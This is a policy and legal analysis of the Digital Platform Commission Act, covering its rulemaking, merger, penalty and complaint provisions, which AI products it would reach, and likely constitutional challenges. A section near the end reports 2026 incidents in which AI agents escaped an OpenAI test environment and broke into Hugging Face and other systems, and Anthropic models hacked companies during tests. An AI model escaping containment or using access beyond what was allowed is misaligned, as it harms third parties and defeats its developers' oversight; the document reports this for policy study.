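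The *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 Section-by-Section Summary* (2023), from Senator Michael Bennet's office, treats the 45 to 90 days as the time limit for the commission's decision, which would make 450 days the maximum. In the bill itself, however, those days are the public comment period, and the commission has no deadline for deciding, so the process could take much longer than 15 months. The final step might add more time, because the standard procedure requires its own public notice and normally a 30-day wait before a rule takes effect. The bill does not make clear whether the earlier comment period would count towards that procedure.

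These numbers are hard to reconcile with Wheeler's praise for the bill's "agile" model. The commission could also write rules without the Council, which would save at least six months, and it would probably do so in an emergency. The Council is less suited to fast-moving products than to problems such as a common format for moving data between services, where engineers from several companies need to agree and a delay does little harm.

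### Mergers

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the FTC and the Justice Department and wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it. The commission bill would require them to also notify the new commission if the buyer or the target was a systemically important platform. The commission could ask for more information and recommend whether the agencies should oppose the deal.

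The commission would judge a merger against its own seven purposes, which go well beyond competition. The FTC and the Justice Department would have to give its recommendation "substantial weight" and could rely on it to reject a merger that broke no antitrust law. For example, the commission could object to a deal like Facebook's purchase of Instagram on the grounds that it would reduce the diversity of views online, even if the commission could not show an effect on competition.

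The commission's role in merger review has two practical limits. First, existing law extends the waiting period when the FTC or the Justice Department requests more information, but the bill does not extend it for the commission's requests, so the commission might have only 30 days to form a view. Second, the bill refers to the agencies "rejecting" a merger, when in practice they have to persuade a court to block it. The bill does not explain how a judge should treat a lawful merger that conflicts only with the commission's purposes, and another clause provides that nothing in the act modifies the antitrust laws.

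### Investigations and researchers' access to data

The commission could inquire into how platforms manage their businesses and obtain "full and complete information" from them and their affiliates, including about data flows. It could also save months by collecting information without approval from the White House budget office, which normally reviews federal agencies' questionnaires under the Paperwork Reduction Act. The bill does not mention subpoenas, so if a company refused to hand over documents, the commission would presumably have to order it to comply and then go to court.

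The bill's research provisions could help fill the gap in evidence on teenagers' mental health that Bennet acknowledged in his floor speech. The commission's research office would have at least 20 staff and could fund outside studies, provided the researchers published their findings. A pilot programme would give approved academics and other nonprofit experts access to data the commission collected from platforms.

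The commission would have to keep users' personal information from becoming public and make "every effort" to avoid harming the platform's business interests. Companies could use the second requirement to argue against releasing embarrassing data. Researchers would see only what the commission had already obtained, unless it wrote disclosure rules requiring the largest platforms to share data with them directly.

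### Complaints and private lawsuits

Any person, city, state attorney general or state commission could complain to the commission that a platform had broken the law, even if they had not suffered direct harm. The commission would send the complaint to the platform, which could compensate the complainant or answer in writing. A platform that paid would owe that complainant nothing more for that violation. If the platform did not satisfy the complaint, the commission would have to investigate and could order it to pay damages.

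The commission would have 180 days from filing to issue a final order on complaints about whether a platform's charges or practices are lawful. That deadline could become a serious burden, because Facebook alone has well over 100 million American users and the commission could not dismiss their complaints for lack of direct harm. It could choose how thoroughly to investigate each complaint, so most would probably get a brief review.

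People who claimed a platform had harmed them could instead sue in federal court to enforce the act and the commission's rules. State attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents. These lawsuits would not depend on the commission's willingness to act, so if a new president appointed commissioners who opposed regulation, private plaintiffs and states could still enforce the existing rules until the commission repealed them.

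### Orders and penalties

If the commission believed a company had violated the act, or was about to, it could order the company to stop or to compensate the victims. The commission or the attorney general could then ask a federal court to enforce the order.

Platforms that knowingly violated the act would face civil penalties, which the commission would set at whatever level it thought would deter future violations. Each violation would count separately, as would each day of a continuing violation, but a platform's penalties in a year could not exceed 15 percent of its global revenue in the previous year.

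Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported revenue of about $201 billion for 2025. Its penalties in 2026 would have been capped at 15 percent of that, or about $30 billion, which is roughly half of its 2025 profit of about $60 billion. The cap for late annual reports, at 1 percent of revenue, would have been about $2 billion. The FTC's record $5 billion privacy penalty against Facebook in 2019 was about 9 percent of the company's revenue in the previous year, and the EU's Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6 percent.

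The calculation assumes that "digital platform" means the whole company. The bill defines a platform as an online service, so Meta could argue that Facebook and Instagram are separate platforms and that the cap on a penalty against Instagram depends only on Instagram's revenue. This distinction could matter even more to a company like Alphabet, which runs several large services.

A more basic drafting problem is that the penalty section covers knowing violations of "this Act" but does not mention the commission's rules, whereas the sections on private suits and state attorneys general cover both. A company could therefore argue that breaking a rule does not expose it to a civil penalty, which matters because nearly all of a platform's duties would come from the rules. A court might well read the section more broadly, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a reference to the rules.

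### Forbearance and appeals

The commission could decline to regulate a platform or class of platforms because of its size, revenue, market share or other attributes, and could reverse that decision later. This power, called forbearance, is one way it could spare start-ups, in addition to the exemption for small businesses as defined by the Small Business Administration.

A platform could also petition the commission not to enforce a particular rule. The petition would lapse if the commission did not grant it within 18 months, or 21 with an extension, though the platform could file again. This reverses the default in telecommunications law, under which a company's petition succeeds automatically if the FCC does not deny it in time. Companies therefore could not win exemptions just by overwhelming the commission with petitions.

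However, the bill gives no criteria for granting a petition, so a commission friendly to the industry could use this power to suspend many rules. State commissions would also have to stop applying any rule the federal commission had suspended in this way. The bill has no general preemption clause (a clause displacing state law), so this is its only express limit on state enforcement.

Anyone harmed by a commission decision could appeal within 30 days of its public notice. Under the bill, appeals would go straight to a federal court of appeals, either in Washington or in the circuit where the person lives, although Senator Michael Bennet's office wrote that they would go to federal district courts. Skipping the district courts would help the commission settle the status of its rules sooner. The court could suspend a decision while it heard the case.

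### Budget and the five-year review

The 2023 bill authorised $100 million for fiscal year 2023, $200 million for 2024, $300 million for 2025, $450 million for 2026, and $500 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The commission's funding would start at less than a quarter of the FTC's fiscal year 2025 budget of about $426 million and end about 17 percent above it, although the commission would cover a single sector. Its largest annual budget would still be less than Meta's average daily revenue in 2025.

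An authorisation only sets how much Congress may provide, so lawmakers would still have to appropriate the money each year and could give the commission much less. The CFPB, one of the precedents Bennet cites, gets its funding from the Federal Reserve so that it does not depend on annual votes, but his commission would depend on them. The commission could also accept unconditional gifts, subject to rules against conflicts of interest.

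At least five years after the bill became law, the president would have to set up a ten-member panel to assess the commission. The president and the Democratic and Republican leaders of each chamber of Congress would choose two members each, so the president's party would pick six of the ten. The panel would report on how well the commission worked, suggest reforms and recommend whether to keep it.

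The panel's review would be a limited check on the commission. The bill sets an earliest date for it, five years after enactment, but no latest date, so a president could postpone it. If the Senate were slow to confirm commissioners, the panel could have little to evaluate. The commission would also continue regardless of the panel's recommendations, unless Congress abolished it.

### What changed between the versions?

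The *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022 Section-by-Section Summary* (2022), from Senator Michael Bennet's office, describes an agency with almost the same structure as the one proposed in 2023. The main changes concerned AI and children.

| Provision | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic processes | Those that determine how platforms present information | Also those that make decisions or generate content |
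| Possible algorithm rules for the largest platforms | Fairness, transparency, no harmful bias | Also auditing, accountability and explainability |
| Public risk assessments | Spread of harmful content | Also harms from algorithmic processes |
| Code Council | General codes and standards | Also algorithmic transparency and accountability |
| Children | No specific code | Design code and age verification standards |
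| Penalty cap | 15 percent of global revenue | Unchanged |
| Budget | $100 million, rising to $500 million | Unchanged |

The 2022 bill already had the five commissioners, the 18-seat Code Council and the same criteria for systemically important platforms. According to Hendrix, it also had a research office of at least 20 staff and provisions on mergers and complaints, which the 2023 bill kept. The 2023 bill gave the commission more responsibilities on AI and a new duty to protect children, but did not strengthen its penalties or increase its funding.

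Keith's account of the September 2026 reintroduction describes the same kind of agency, with authority to write and enforce rules for platforms. He reported that supporters said these rules could cover data portability, interoperability and oversight of algorithms, all of which were in the 2023 text. The budget would need rewriting because the 2023 schedule reached its full $500 million in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026.

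## Which AI companies and AI harms would the commission reach?

The commission could regulate only digital platforms, so its power over AI depends on which AI products fit that term. Bennet and Welch started with a definition that suited social networks and online marketplaces, and in 2023 they added AI-generated content to it without changing the rest. The bill clearly covers the algorithms behind a social media feed and excludes a model that a company is still testing internally. It is less clear whether the bill covers ChatGPT.

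### How the bill defines its terms

Under the 2023 bill, a digital platform is an online service that "serves as an intermediary facilitating interactions". Bennet and Welch list these interactions in two parts:

- those between users;
- those between users and sellers on the service, or between users and the service itself when it offers its own goods and services, "including content primarily generated by algorithmic processes".

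The last seven words are new. *Federal AI Legislation* (Lenhart, 2023), a survey from George Washington University, quotes the 2022 definition, which was otherwise identical. The addition means AI-generated text or images count as something a service offers its users.

The two parts of the definition of a platform are joined by "and", so on a strict reading a service must meet both, and a chatbot that deals with one person at a time would not qualify. The summary from Senator Michael Bennet's office uses "or" instead. Another clause supports that reading by exempting businesses whose online sales are a trivial part of the whole, such as a restaurant chain that sells gift cards on its website. The chain does not connect its customers with each other, so on the strict reading it would need no exemption. A court would therefore probably treat either part as enough.

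"Intermediary" is also an odd word for a chatbot, whose users deal with the company's own product. An intermediary normally stands between two other parties, as eBay does between buyers and sellers. But the definition expressly includes dealings between users and "the online service", so Bennet and Welch seem to have used the word loosely.

The term "online service" is much broader. It includes consumer-facing websites, back-end support systems and any "other facilitator of online transactions and activities", which covers almost any software people use over the internet. The bill does not define "user", so it is unclear whether a business customer counts as one.

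The bill's exclusions for small businesses and news organisations could matter for AI companies. Small businesses are excluded unless the commission designates them as systemically important, and the Small Business Administration has 180 days to decide what counts as small. That agency usually sets its limits by number of employees or annual revenue, so an AI company with a few dozen staff could be excluded even if it reaches millions of people. The news exclusion covers only organisations that write, edit and report their own news, so a service that uses AI to summarise other people's articles probably could not rely on it.

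An "algorithmic process" is a computational process that uses personal information or other data to make a decision, generate content, or determine what information users see and in what order. The term would also cover processes that don't use AI, such as a formula that sorts hotels by price. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Senator Bennet proposes federal commission to regulate artificial intelligence* (2023) notes that the definition has no exception for processes in which a human has the authority to decide. The definition also does not require the process to have a legal or similar effect on anyone. European and Colorado privacy law are narrower in both respects. The commission's rules could therefore cover software that only advises a human moderator.

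### What could the commission require of a platform's AI?

The commission's purpose of keeping algorithmic processes "fair, transparent, and safe" applies to all platforms above the small-business limit, so the commission could write general rules to carry it out. This is its broadest and vaguest power over AI because the bill does not define "safe".

The provisions on audits, explainability and public risk assessments apply only to systemically important platforms. A rule on risk assessments might require Meta to publish how often Instagram's recommendations to teenagers included posts about self-harm and what the company had done about the problem.

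These assessments would cover the spread of content. No clause requires a company to test what a new model can do before releasing it, a requirement Altman had proposed at the Senate hearing. Companies would not have to report accidents either.

### Which AI products would count as digital platforms?

| Product or activity | Does the bill cover it? | Could the strictest rules apply? |
|---|---|---|
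| Social media feed | Yes | Yes |
| Consumer chatbot app | Arguably | Probably not, unless its users interact with each other |
| Sale of model access to other businesses | Arguably, but less clearly | Very unlikely |
| Openly downloadable model | No, although the site that hosts it may be a platform | No |
| Training or testing inside a frontier AI developer | No, although the commission might obtain information about it | No |

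The commission would most clearly reach social media feeds. Facebook and Instagram connect users with each other and with advertisers, and the 2022 version already counted the software that ranks their posts as an algorithmic process. The 2023 version also covers posts and pictures that the platform's own AI generates. If someone made a fake video of a candidate with another company's tool and posted it on Instagram, the commission could regulate how Instagram recommended the video, but that would give it no power over the company that made the tool.

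Readers of the bill disagree about whether it covers **consumer chatbots**. The most direct expert comment comes from Lenhart (2023), in *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)*. She doubted that the new wording changed the definition of a platform much, because it still seemed to be aimed at platforms that connect users, and she wrote that "a service in which one user uses a chatbot may evade coverage". Fox Business' *Democratic senator proposes new federal agency to regulate AI* implied that chatbots would be covered, reporting that the definition of an algorithmic process included making decisions and generating content, two of ChatGPT's main abilities. The report is correct about that definition, but using an algorithmic process does not by itself make a company a platform.

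The bill probably covers ChatGPT. ChatGPT's users interact with an online service that offers them generated text, and it was the best-known product of that kind when Bennet and Welch added the seven words. In a statement that Axios quoted, Bennet said he wanted an agency to "ensure AI tools and digital platforms operate in the public interest". Lenhart's doubt is still reasonable, because the new words would have some effect even if they did not cover chatbots. They would still cover AI content that a social network or an online shop offers alongside its other services.

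Lenhart commented only on chatbots. For other cases, the only guide is the bill's text, which no court or agency has had to apply.

Many AI companies **sell access to their models to other businesses**, whose software sends requests to the model and receives the answers. This looks like a "back-end" system, which the definition of an online service mentions, and it offers generated content directly. But it is unclear whether the businesses count as users. The bill refers elsewhere to "business users", which suggests that they can, but the summary from Bennet's office describes platforms in terms of consumers. If a court followed the summary, the commission could regulate only the business that built a product on the model.

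If a small firm built a tutoring app on Anthropic's model Claude, the firm might be exempt as a small business, and Anthropic might not count as a platform when it acts only as a supplier. The commission could demand information from platforms and from companies under common control with them, but not from independent suppliers. It might therefore have no power over a harmful tutoring app. By contrast, a cloud service that sells access to many companies' models, as Amazon's does, is plainly an intermediary between users and sellers.

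An **openly downloadable model** is a file of weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model without an online service, so the bill would not apply to that use. Hugging Face, a site where developers publish, download and discuss AI models, connects its users with each other, so it fits the definition better than ChatGPT does. The commission could write rules for the site, but they would have little effect on copies people had already downloaded.

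Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, do some of their riskiest work before they release anything. The bill covers services that facilitate interactions between users or with them. Training and internal testing don't involve the public, so the bill would not cover them. A laboratory with no public product would be outside the bill.

OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to classify because each also runs a chatbot. Their status depends partly on whether "digital platform" means the service or the company behind it, an ambiguity that also affects the cap on penalties. The definition refers to a service, and one clause adds that if a service is "segregable" from its owner, the service is a platform and the owner is not. Bennet and Welch attached this clause to the exemption for businesses with trivial online sales, so it may not apply to AI companies.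 OpenAI could still cite it to argue that the commission may regulate ChatGPT but none of OpenAI's other activities.

The commission would have clearer authority to request information. It could obtain information from the owners of platforms if it needed that information for its own duties.

### Why might a chatbot escape the strictest rules?

Of the four criteria for systemically important platforms, the main obstacle for a chatbot is "significant engagement among users". Someone who asks ChatGPT for help with an essay is engaging with software, not other users. On the most natural reading, a chatbot used only in this way would not meet this criterion, even if it had hundreds of millions of users and a large effect on the economy.

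The commission could reply that "engagement" has its usual meaning in the technology industry, which is how much people use a product. This argument is weak because the bill's examples, such as private groups and shared posts, all involve users dealing with each other. The commission could also point to social features. OpenAI added group chats to ChatGPT in November 2025, and these resemble the "private groups" in the bill, but the commission would have to show that people used them enough to be significant. OpenAI could also remove the feature to avoid designation.

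The last reply depends on the bill's use of "may" in one subsection, which lets the commission designate platforms, and "shall" in the next, which requires it to designate those that meet all the criteria. The commission could argue that the criteria only list the platforms it must designate, leaving it free to designate others. But the bill gives no other test for choosing them, and a court might doubt that Congress meant to leave the choice completely open.

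If these arguments failed, the commission could not use its specific powers over audits, risk assessments and data portability against ChatGPT. It could still write general rules for the service, demand information and act on complaints, and the same cap on penalties would apply. It might try to require audits through a general rule, but OpenAI would answer that Congress had listed audits only among the rules for the largest platforms.

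Meta's AI assistant is available inside Instagram and WhatsApp, and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, is available inside X. If the commission designated those networks, it could audit their chatbots. A chatbot outside a social network would face lighter rules, even if more people used it. Bennet could fix this with a short amendment that counted users' engagement with the service itself.

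### Would the bill have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion?

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that can carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped from a closed OpenAI test environment. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the agents used two OpenAI models, one of them an advanced internal prototype, to break into several outside systems, including Hugging Face's. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July and said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test.

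No clause of the commission bill would have made this test unlawful, and none deals with how a company contains a model during testing. The commission could write rules for the largest platforms on subjects such as bias, harmful content and transparency, but those rules would have applied to OpenAI only if the commission had designated one of its services.

The nearest basis for a rule on testing is the commission's purpose of keeping algorithmic processes "safe". Before the incident, the commission could have tried to require platforms to isolate experimental systems from the internet. It could have cited the bill's recommendation that it draw on the duty of care, since breaking into a stranger's computers is the kind of harm to others that duty is meant to prevent. OpenAI would have had good grounds to object that the prototype was not part of any service to the public and that the recommendation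 is not binding. Another purpose mentions "access to government services and public safety", but this seems to be about reaching services such as the police.

Without such a rule, the commission would have had little to enforce. Hugging Face could have sent it a complaint, but would have had to identify a violation of the act, and civil penalties require a knowing violation. Hugging Face would have had to rely on existing law, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. That law's central offences require intent, a requirement that is hard to apply when an AI system chose the target.

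The commission's investigative power would have been more useful. If ChatGPT is a platform, the commission could have asked OpenAI for its records of the test and its reasons for leaving the safeguards off. OpenAI might have objected that the commission did not need this information to regulate ChatGPT. The commission would have learned of the intrusion only when everyone else did, because OpenAI would have had no duty to report it.

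The commission would have had clearer authority over Hugging Face, the victim, than over OpenAI. Because Hugging Face is a platform, the commission could have required it to protect its users' accounts and data as a matter of consumer protection. The commission probably could not have required OpenAI to keep its agents away from Hugging Face.

The answer would be similar for the other incidents of 2026. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Further disclosures followed in September, some involving government websites, according to Lau and colleagues. Bennet and Welch also released their new plan in September. Keith's report on the plan quoted Bennet's statement from May 2023 and mentioned no measures on testing or containment,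 though the plan may have some. Other lawmakers had already introduced bills that dealt directly with frontier developers.

### Which AI risks does Bennet worry about?

The bill's gaps match Bennet's account of the danger. The bill's findings, which give the reasons for the law, list seven harms from digital platforms: damage to small businesses, the collapse of local journalism, addiction and poor mental health, disinformation and hate speech, the loss of privacy, radicalisation, and discrimination. They then describe generative AI as threatening to "magnify" these harms. If AI mainly makes the existing problems of platforms worse, it is reasonable for a platform regulator to oversee it.

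Children have been the most consistent theme. In his June 2023 floor speech, quoted in The Durango Herald, Bennet said that parents had not agreed to "run a science experiment on our children" with chatbots that their own makers "barely understand". The second half of that remark comes close to a broader worry that developers cannot predict or control the AI they build, but Bennet used it to make a point about children.

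The bill would address Bennet's three main concerns unequally. It is strongest on children, because the commission could apply the age-appropriate design code to a chatbot without designating it as systemically important. On misinformation, the commission could examine how a large social network spreads false stories, but it could not use the same powers on an undesignated chatbot that makes them up. The bill is weakest on AI companies' market power. The rules on data portability and interoperability, and the commission's role in mergers, all depend on designation, so an undesignated company could dominate the chatbot market without being subject to them.

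Bennet has said much less about loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its developer's supervision, or about AI that helps people make weapons. Neither appears in the bill's findings or in his letter to Schumer of 19 September 2023, which asked for a new agency, though the letter's reference to "the safety and security of the American people, especially our kids" is broad enough to include both. His objection to Trump's order on state AI laws in December 2025 also mentioned children and consumers. This does not show that he dismisses these risks, since he may have raised them in less prominent remarks or on the Intelligence Committee, which does much of its work in private.

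His emphasis was common when he wrote the first version. Lenhart found that the bills of 2021 and 2022 mostly dealt with "near-term risks", such as market power, discrimination, manipulation and harmful content. In 2023 lawmakers also began to consider "existential" risks, which she called more speculative, including AI that could escape from data centres. The Hugging Face intrusion did not come close to threatening human survival, but it did involve AI systems escaping their developer's control.

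Some senators have since been much more direct. Bernie Sanders, Welch's fellow senator from Vermont, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that there was a new story almost every day about their companies "losing control" of AI. According to Common Dreams, he also warned that using AI to create new viruses could lead to bioweapons that would kill tens of millions of people.

The commission would have more power over AI's use in making weapons than over loss of control of AI. It could probably use its "safe" purpose to set rules for a public chatbot's safeguards against helping someone make a dangerous virus, because those safeguards are part of the service. Someone could still get around the rules by running an openly downloadable model. Loss of control can happen in a laboratory before the public has any access to the system, as it did at OpenAI. To address that, Congress would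 have to give the commission authority over AI developers whether or not they run a platform.

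## Would the commission survive in court?

If Congress passed the commission bill, platforms would probably sue within months. In *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023), the Supreme Court let companies challenge the constitutionality of an agency's structure in federal district court without waiting for the agency to finish its case against them. The commission itself would probably survive, but the president would control it much more closely than Bennet's term "independent agency" implies, and courts could strike down some of its powers over penalties and speech.

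### Could the president dismiss the commissioners?

The bill has no clause limiting the president's power to dismiss commissioners, which mattered less in 2023 than it does now. The law that created the Securities and Exchange Commission has no such clause either, but for decades judges assumed that the president could not dismiss its members at will.

The governing precedent is now *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. Rebecca Slaughter, one of the two Democratic FTC commissioners Trump dismissed in March 2025, had sued because the FTC's statute allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss the officers who exercise it. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the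 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners.

Roberts's reasoning relied on the FTC's powers to issue binding rules, decide cases in-house and sue in federal court. Bennet's commission would have all of these powers, so a president could dismiss a commissioner for any reason, including a vote the White House disliked.

The party limit would do little to prevent this, since it restricts appointments, not dismissals. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that presidents can evade such limits by firing every commissioner from the other party. She cited the FTC, which had only two commissioners left. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that Trump had also fired Democratic members of agencies that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe products.

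A president could also stop the commission from adopting rules by dismissing any three members. That would leave it without its three-member quorum until the Senate confirmed a replacement.

Congress could not solve the problem by adding a clause that protects commissioners from dismissal. In earlier cases the Court struck out such clauses and left the rest of the statute in force, so the commission would continue under presidential control. Bennet also could not easily copy the Federal Reserve, because a new platform regulator has no comparable history. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court upheld the protection of the Fed's governors in *Trump v. Cook*, citing the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which goes back to the early national banks.

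The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a briefing for Congress, suggests procedural changes instead, such as raising the quorum or requiring a supermajority for important votes. No party could hold more than three of the five seats on Bennet's commission, so a rule that needed four votes would always need support from outside the largest party. If the president dismissed the minority members, the commission could not adopt rules at all. The president could therefore paralyse the commission, but could not make rules through one party's members alone. The Congressional Research Service warns that such requirements could slow an agency or stop it from acting.

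Congress might also be able to protect a purely advisory body. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist it with its own functions, and cited an earlier decision that treated investigating and informing as help to Congress. On that reasoning, Bennet could move the commission's research office into a separate body that reports to Congress. But the Court did not define where executive power ends, so this design would carry some risk.

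Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about its consequences. He wrote that Congress gave agencies broad powers assuming presidents would not fully control them, and that taking those powers back may now require enough votes to override a veto. Congress might therefore be unable to weaken Bennet's commission if a later president misused it.

### Could the commission fine a company without a jury?

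The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in lawsuits of the kind that English common law courts heard. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the SEC had fined George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, and his firm $300,000 in a proceeding before one of its own judges. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that they were entitled to a jury, mainly because the fine was meant to punish or deter instead of compensating victims, and traditionally only courts of law could impose such a remedy. The majority also stressed that securities fraud closely resembles common law fraud.

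The clause at risk gives the commission power to set civil penalties at whatever amount would "deter future violations". Bennet and Welch did not specify who would impose them. If the government had to sue in a district court, the company could ask for a jury, so *Jarkesy* would not be an obstacle. A penalty imposed by the commission itself would probably be unconstitutional, because the company could only go to an appeals court, which would review the commission's record without a jury.

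*FCC v. AT&T*, decided on 4 June 2026, points to a way the commission could impose penalties without violating the right to a jury trial. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026), the FCC had penalised AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for mishandling customers' location data. One federal appeals court agreed with AT&T that it should have had a jury, while another rejected the same argument from Verizon. The Supreme Court sided with the FCC by eight votes to one. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) reported that the justices saw the FCC's orders as statements of the agency's views that did not require the carriers to pay right away. The Notice & Comment blog post *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* adds that the Court also relied on the carriers' explicit statutory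 right to a jury before the penalties could be enforced.

Bennet and Welch left out the section of the Communications Act that saved the FCC in court. They could add a clause under which a platform owes nothing until the government wins a trial *de novo*, a fresh trial in district court that does not rely on the agency's findings. The clause should also cover the daily charges for late annual reports. This would slow enforcement, especially in the largest cases.

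The bill recommends that the commission draw on common law duties, which could strengthen a company's claim to a jury. In *Jarkesy*, the Court distinguished securities fraud from violations of technical workplace safety standards, which a 1977 precedent let an agency punish without a jury. A rule on data formats would resemble those standards, but a case under a rule based on the duty of care would be much more like an ordinary negligence claim.

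The commission's power to order a platform to pay damages to a complainant is at least as vulnerable, because juries traditionally decide disputes over money between private parties. Congress could remove this power without losing much, since the bill already lets people who claim harm sue in federal court.

### Does the bill give the commission too much power?

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot hand its lawmaking power to an agency, but it can give an agency wide discretion if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. A challenger would point to the commission's seven purposes, which include keeping algorithmic processes "fair, transparent, and safe", and to undefined terms such as "harmful content".

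The commission would probably win this argument under current law. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a programme that charges telecommunications companies to subsidise phone and internet service, although Congress had set no numerical limit on the charges. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a majority of six that Congress must make clear the general policy an agency should pursue and the boundaries of its authority. In *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), the Court also upheld Bennet and Welch's main standard, "the public interest, convenience, and necessity", for the FCC. But the FCC was using it to regulate access to a limited number of radio frequencies, while the commission would apply it to most of the online economy.

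Three justices dissented in *Consumers' Research*, and they could gain allies in a case about a much broader statute. In the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision, Roberts himself called the FTC's mandate to define "unfair or deceptive" practices "startlingly abstract".

The dismissal ruling, *Slaughter*, could affect this question in either direction. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in *Consumers' Research* that broad delegations to independent agencies were especially troubling because voters could not hold anyone responsible for the results. Voters can now hold the president responsible, which may ease that concern. Gorsuch argues instead that the Court should police these agencies' powers more strictly now that the president controls them.

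The **Code Council** raises a related problem, since six of its 18 members would represent the industry. In *Schechter Poultry* (1935), the Court struck down a New Deal law that let the president approve codes of fair competition, many of which trade associations had written. Bennet's version is much safer, because the commission would decide on every code and the bill expressly denies the Council the power to make rules. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court rejected a similar objection to a private company's role in the subsidy programme because the FCC kept the final decision.

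### Who would decide what the bill means?

Until 2024, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still find the agency's view persuasive.

This matters for AI because the bill leaves it unclear whether a chatbot is a "digital platform" and whether talking to one counts as "engagement among users". The commission could not settle either question by writing a rule. If OpenAI challenged the commission's authority over ChatGPT, the judges would decide the best reading of the law themselves.

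Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion. Bennet and Welch did this in one important place, letting the commission define "significant nationwide economic, social, or political impacts". A court would check that the commission stayed within the bounds of that phrase and gave good reasons, but would not substitute its own definition. The sponsors could use the same wording elsewhere, but it would be better for Congress to specify in the bill which AI companies it covers.

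The major questions doctrine would also limit the commission. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could claim an extraordinary power. If the commission relied on the word "safe" in the bill to require its approval before a company released a new AI model, the company would argue that Congress had not mentioned approvals, and it would probably win. Ordinary rules on audits or data portability for the largest platforms would be much easier to defend because the bill lists those subjects.

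The bill's 30-day limit on appeals would also not stop a platform from waiting until someone sued it and then arguing that the commission had misread the law. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), which concerned a similar process for FCC orders, the Supreme Court held that a district court hearing a later enforcement case need not accept the agency's interpretation. Congress could expressly bar such late challenges.

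### Would the commission be a censor?

Critics say the bill would make the commission a censor, and they can cite parts of its text. The findings list "disinformation and hate speech" among the harms of platforms, although the First Amendment protects most false or hateful speech. The Code Council could draft "behavioral codes", and the largest platforms might have to report on "harmful content". A platform facing large penalties might delete lawful posts to be safe.

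The dismissal ruling strengthens this objection, because commissioners who refused to pursue the president's critics could lose their jobs. The FCC is the main model for Bennet's commission. In his *Slaughter* concurrence, Gorsuch recalled that the FCC's chairman had objected to a late-night host's remarks in 2025 and suggested the agency would have more work to do if broadcasters took no action.

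The bill's sponsors can reasonably reply that no clause lets the commission order a platform to remove a post or ban a user. The codes would govern platforms' behaviour, not users', and the provision on harmful content calls for public assessments. Bennet and Welch also included a finding that federal regulation has promoted "a diversity of viewpoints" consistently with the First Amendment. This reply deals well with direct censorship but less well with indirect pressure, because the commission would judge whether a platform's assessments were adequate and could investigate the company on other matters.

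The leading case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), on Texas and Florida laws that restricted how large platforms moderate content. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that when Facebook selects and ranks other people's posts according to its own standards, it is engaging in expression. Texas could not override those choices to create what it thought was a better balance of views.

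Bennet's commission could make the same mistake as Texas. One of its purposes is a "marketplace of ideas with a diversity of views", but a rule that made Facebook show more conservative or more progressive posts would almost certainly fail. A rule against "harmful" or "abusive" bias in recommendations would also be legally vulnerable if the commission used it to decide which opinions deserved more attention.

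*Moody* did not decide whether the First Amendment protects feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply none of the platform's own content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, concurring, wondered whether the First Amendment analysis might change if a company left its moderation decisions to AI. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let most of a California law on "addictive" feeds for minors stand for the time being, partly because the plaintiffs had not shown that all such feeds were expressive. The commission would have more room to regulate a feed designed only to keep people scrolling than one with an editorial policy.

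Some of the commission's public reporting requirements may also violate the First Amendment. Governments can generally require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about their services, but California also made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that these reports probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to take public positions on controversial questions. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce that part of the law. The commission's risk assessments of "harmful content" could be challenged on the same grounds. Its rules on publishing terms of service should be safer, since they would only require a platform to tell users its rules.

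Daphne Keller, a platform regulation scholar at Stanford, has warned that officials can use transparency requirements to influence what platforms allow. Platforms have some protection under *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike. A "voluntary" code would therefore be unlawful if the commission threatened companies that refused to sign it, although a company would have to prove the threat.

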